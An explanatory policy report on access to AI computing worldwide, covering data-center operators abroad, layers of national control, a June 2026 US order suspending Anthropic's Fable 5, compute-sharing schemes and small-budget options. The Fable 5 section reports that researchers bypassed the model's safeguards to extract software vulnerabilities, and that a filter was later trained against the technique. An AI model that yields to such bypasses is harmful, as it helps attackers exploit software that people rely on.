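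The maps also leave out chips that a provider leases to a single tenant. In 2023 Malaysia had one public region with AI chips, all of them V100s. Since then, operators have filled large data centers in Johor with newer chips, mostly for Chinese companies. A startup in Kuala Lumpur can't rent those chips on demand, so the public cloud count may be a better guide to what it can use nearby.

It could also rent in another country, which works well for training but less well for services that must respond instantly.

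### Who runs data centers outside the United States

A data center's location doesn't reveal who operates it. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They searched country by country with an AI search tool, checked the results by hand, and stopped in the third quarter of 2024. The projects include supercomputers, clouds and ordinary data centers, and some were only planned. Their combined investment value was $360 billion.

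Few projects disclose their chips, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the investment.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
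| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The shares of investment are very uncertain because some operators are unknown. If all of the unknown operators were domestic companies, domestic operators would have 47 percent of the investment, about the same as American ones. If the unknown investment is split in the same proportions as the known investment, the American share would be about 75 percent. Investment is also an imperfect measure, because large buyers get discounts and construction costs vary between countries. China discloses little about its facilities, which makes its share look smaller than it is.

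Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48 percent of the capacity elsewhere, the US government could claim authority over about 76 percent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). This is weaker than control, since host countries may object.

### Four kinds of control over one data center

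Governments often describe domestic data centers as "sovereign compute," meaning computing capacity under their own control. Suppose a Kenyan company owns a data center in Nairobi, Microsoft runs the servers, and the chips come from Nvidia. Four facts then give someone a degree of control:

- The location gives Kenya's government the power to tax the site, inspect it and, if necessary, shut it down.
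- Ownership lets the Kenyan company decide whether to expand, sell or change operators, within its contracts.
- Operation gives the United States a claim through Microsoft, because American law can require American companies to hand over data stored abroad. Washington could also order Microsoft to stop serving a customer.
- Chip supply gives the United States another claim. It can refuse licenses for replacements, and its export rules continue to apply to the chips already in Nairobi.

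Replacing Microsoft with a Kenyan operator would remove only the third of these claims. Chip supply is much harder to change. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

The later Oxford study reserves its highest level of sovereignty for countries where domestic companies operate data centers on home soil. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify. The European countries would fail a stricter test that included chips. The census may also have missed countries that qualify through a small local provider.

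Large technology companies now sell governments products that can give a country more control over its data and over where a model runs. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, has surveyed these "sovereignty" offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They can help keep medical records under local law, for example. But a government that buys one still depends on the company for updates, and often for the chips or the model itself.

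Complete independence is a poor standard for most countries. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. CSET says that a state can control some layers of its AI systems and depend on foreigners for others, and that a country behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from controlling it.

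### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order showed the risk of depending on another country's AI models. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of its strongest model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for cyber defense. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

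Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, though its older models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also warns companies that their own software might be sending requests to a restricted model automatically. BIS had concluded in 2014 that using software on a server does not export the software, but this did not protect these users.

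The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the weaker models included China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic did the testing itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

American organizations got access back first. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 was still restricted then (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, but Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for its international partners that day. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July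 1, 19 days after the order.

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the US government earlier access to powerful models for testing. Foreign users could do little but wait while Anthropic, an American company, negotiated with the US government.

This was a fairly mild test of dependence, because few customers could have built much on three-day-old models and most could switch to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. A longer order covering every American model would do far more damage.

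This order also took the models away from American customers, which gave the US government another reason to end it. A future order could block only foreigners if providers adopt the identity checks that some researchers propose for cloud customers, and American businesses would then have less reason to complain.

### Proposals to share computing

The main proposals differ in who pays for the computing and what the recipients can count on.

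| Scheme | Who pays | Who decides | What users get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | Governments and companies, voluntarily | A UN-linked governing body | Computing, data and training | Proposed in 2024 |
| India summit charter | Nobody has to pay | Each government | No set amount | Agreed in February 2026, voluntary |
| Chips for Peace | The United States and its allies | Member governments | A share of the benefits of safe AI | Proposed in 2024 |
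| EuroHPC | The EU and participating countries | A joint board and national bodies | Time on shared supercomputers | Operating |
| IndiaAI Mission | India's government | India's government | Subsidized rental for Indian users | Operating |

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN advisory body, proposed the UN fund. Donors could give computing time as well as money. The report also recommended a network of training centers where people in poorer countries could learn to use what the fund provided. At the India summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund. For comparison, the chips that Aolani planned to rent to ByteDance in Malaysia cost $2.5 billion. At the price Datasection paid for its servers, $3 billion would buy about 55,000 B200s, or 550 for each of 100 countries, with nothing left for electricity or training.

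At the same summit, governments endorsed a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. Leading AI companies made separate commitments to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. The testing could help speakers of neglected languages, but neither the charter nor the commitments entitle poor countries to any computing.

India's own program is much more concrete. Private companies own the chips, so the state doesn't have to run data centers, and the government pays part of the rent for Indian researchers and startups. By early 2026 the program offered more than 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour. A smaller country could copy the subsidy, but it would have fewer domestic providers to choose from and less bargaining power over prices.

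Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) attaches the most demanding conditions. It is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits widely, and using their control of the chip supply to help stop nonmembers from undercutting these efforts. The proposal would appeal to countries with few chips because rich countries would have to offer something in return for restricting the technology.

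The nuclear precedent is mixed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Remote access would reduce the risk of such diversion, though not for models that a recipient trains and copies off the remote system. The bigger difficulty for recipients is that the countries with the chips would set the terms. A government that lost access to Fable 5 in June might reasonably ask for a guarantee before accepting restrictions on its own AI development.

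*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, 2025) divides benefit-sharing into sharing resources such as computing, access to AI systems, and income from AI. Access to a finished model is the quickest to provide and needs the fewest skills, but the provider can withdraw it. A country that receives computing can adapt models to its own needs if it has the engineers. Money is the most flexible, since a government could spend it on electricity or teachers if those were more urgent, but it is also the hardest to get because someone has to give up the income.

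Europe has the largest working example of regional pooling. The European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. One of them, LUMI in Finland, has nearly 12,000 AI chips. Half its time goes to users from across Europe, and the other half goes to the countries that helped pay for it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. Members include Estonia and Iceland, which would be unlikely to build such a machine alone. EuroHPC's "AI factories" also let startups and small companies apply for free computing time.

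Pooling has drawbacks even in Europe. Users have to apply and sometimes wait, so the system suits a research project better than a commercial service that runs all day. The chips in LUMI come from the American company AMD, so the pool doesn't end dependence on American chips. European countries had a common budget and decades of joint research programs to build on, which most other regions lack.

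### What a small budget buys

A country with a few million dollars to spend can't train a frontier model. Quach and Huang estimate that the final training run for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, cost $50 million to $90 million in computing alone. Later models such as GPT-4.5 cost more than $350 million. But such a country can download and run an open-weight model.

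The comparison below is for a government that wants 64 B200 chips for three years. It uses the prices Datasection reported, which were $3.09 per chip-hour on a three-year contract and about $54,000 to buy each chip. For rental without a contract, it uses $10 per chip-hour. For ownership, it assumes electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, two kilowatts per chip, and two technicians who cost $50,000 a year each.

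| Option | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Rent all 64 on a three-year contract | $5.2 million |
| Rent all 64 on demand, a quarter of the time | $4.2 million |
| Buy all 64 | $4.3 million, plus the building and network |
| Buy them with four other countries | $0.9 million each, plus a fifth of the building and network |

Owning chips looks cheaper than renting them on a long contract, but the building, cooling and spare parts could easily cancel out the savings. A government that needs the chips less than about a quarter of the time should probably rent on demand. Renting also avoids owning machines that lose value as newer ones appear. Buying becomes more attractive if the chips would be in use day and night, provided the government can get them under American export rules.

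The five countries that share a cluster could each use all 64 chips for a fifth of the time, or about 13 chips continuously. Pooling saves the most when members need a lot of computing occasionally, and less if they all want to run public services at once. The host country could also cut off its partners in a dispute, so each partner would be wise to keep copies of its models and data at home.

A cluster of 64 B200 chips is enough for useful work. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at 8-bit precision. A server with eight B200s has about twice that, so the cluster's eight servers could each run a copy. The cluster could also adapt smaller models to a local language or to government forms. But training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take it about 20 years, because training takes roughly six operations per weight for each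 token and Meta used 15 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Many users don't need their own chips. A ministry that wants help drafting letters can subscribe to a commercial model, which is cheaper than buying chips and usually gives it a better model. Quach and Huang point out that the provider can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, and that the ministry has to keep paying for as long as it uses the service.

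Cloud companies also offer credits, which are free computing time up to a stated value. That value can be misleading, because a grant of $1 million would pay for 37 B200s for a year at the contract price but only 11 at the on-demand price. Giving away chips that would otherwise sit idle costs the company little. Credits are a good way to try out a project, but once they run out, the recipient's software may work only on the donor's cloud. A government should ask for credits in chip-hours, with the right to move its data and models elsewhere.

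For most countries with small budgets, the best choice is probably to rent from more than one provider and pay for a small share of a regional reserve. Quach and Huang recommend making dependence "productive, diversified, measurable, and reversible" rather than trying to end it. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* similarly argues for a minimal amount of pooled computing, enough to make a country's rules credible and to let it leave a foreign provider. A reserve serves these purposes only if engineers regularly practice moving essential services onto it. During the June order, a hospital with an untested backup might have been no better off than a hospital with no backup.

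National ownership of computing makes more sense for work that can't be done abroad, such as processing military or medical records, and for countries with cheap electricity and steady demand. Countries that used it to try to get frontier models would spend a great deal and be disappointed with the results.

### Skills, data and electricity

Critics argue that access to computing achieves little in a country without engineers, suitable data or reliable power. The record of data center projects partly supports them. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks in 12 percent of the 775 projects they studied, and in 21 percent of those in Nigeria. Common causes included political and regulatory problems and shortages of money, energy, skilled workers and chips. The poorest countries did not have the highest setback rates, perhaps because companies don't start projects where they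 expect power failures.

Hosting data centers doesn't necessarily teach local people to build AI, either. Quach and Huang count about $286 billion in projects that foreign investors announced in AI-related industries in the ASEAN+3 countries from 2022 to 2025. Less than half a percent of that, $1.3 billion, was for research and development. Most of the rest was for factories and data centers, which may employ engineers but usually leave the design of chips and models to the foreign owner.

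The electricity objection is strongest for large clusters. The 64 chips in the example would draw about 128 kilowatts, which a small site with backup generators could supply. A 100-megawatt data center would need almost 800 times as much and could strain the grid of a small country. Renting chips abroad avoids the problem for training, although users still need power and an internet connection to use the finished model.

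Data is harder to buy than computing power. A developer can fine-tune an open-weight model for a small fraction of the cost of training one, but fine-tuning requires good examples in the right language. If a country's court records exist only on paper, someone has to scan and check them before a model can learn from them, which requires clerks and legal permission more than chips.

How much a country could gain also depends on the work its people do. The International Labour Organization, as cited by Quach and Huang, found that AI could affect the tasks of 42 percent of workers in Singapore but only 23 percent across Southeast Asia. The World Bank, however, estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16 percent of jobs in developing economies, close to the 19 percent in rich ones. Both estimates describe potential effects, and a clerk without a reliable connection or training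 would benefit little.

Governments still have good reason to provide some computing before people have the skills to use it, because people learn by using the machines. Researchers who can't get computing at home may leave, and ITPro reports concern that developing countries are already losing talented developers this way. A government could start by renting fewer chips and hiring more people. A fifth of the $5.2 million rental budget would pay seven engineers $50,000 a year for three years. If they found enough useful work for the remaining chips, the government would have a much better basis for deciding whether to rent more.
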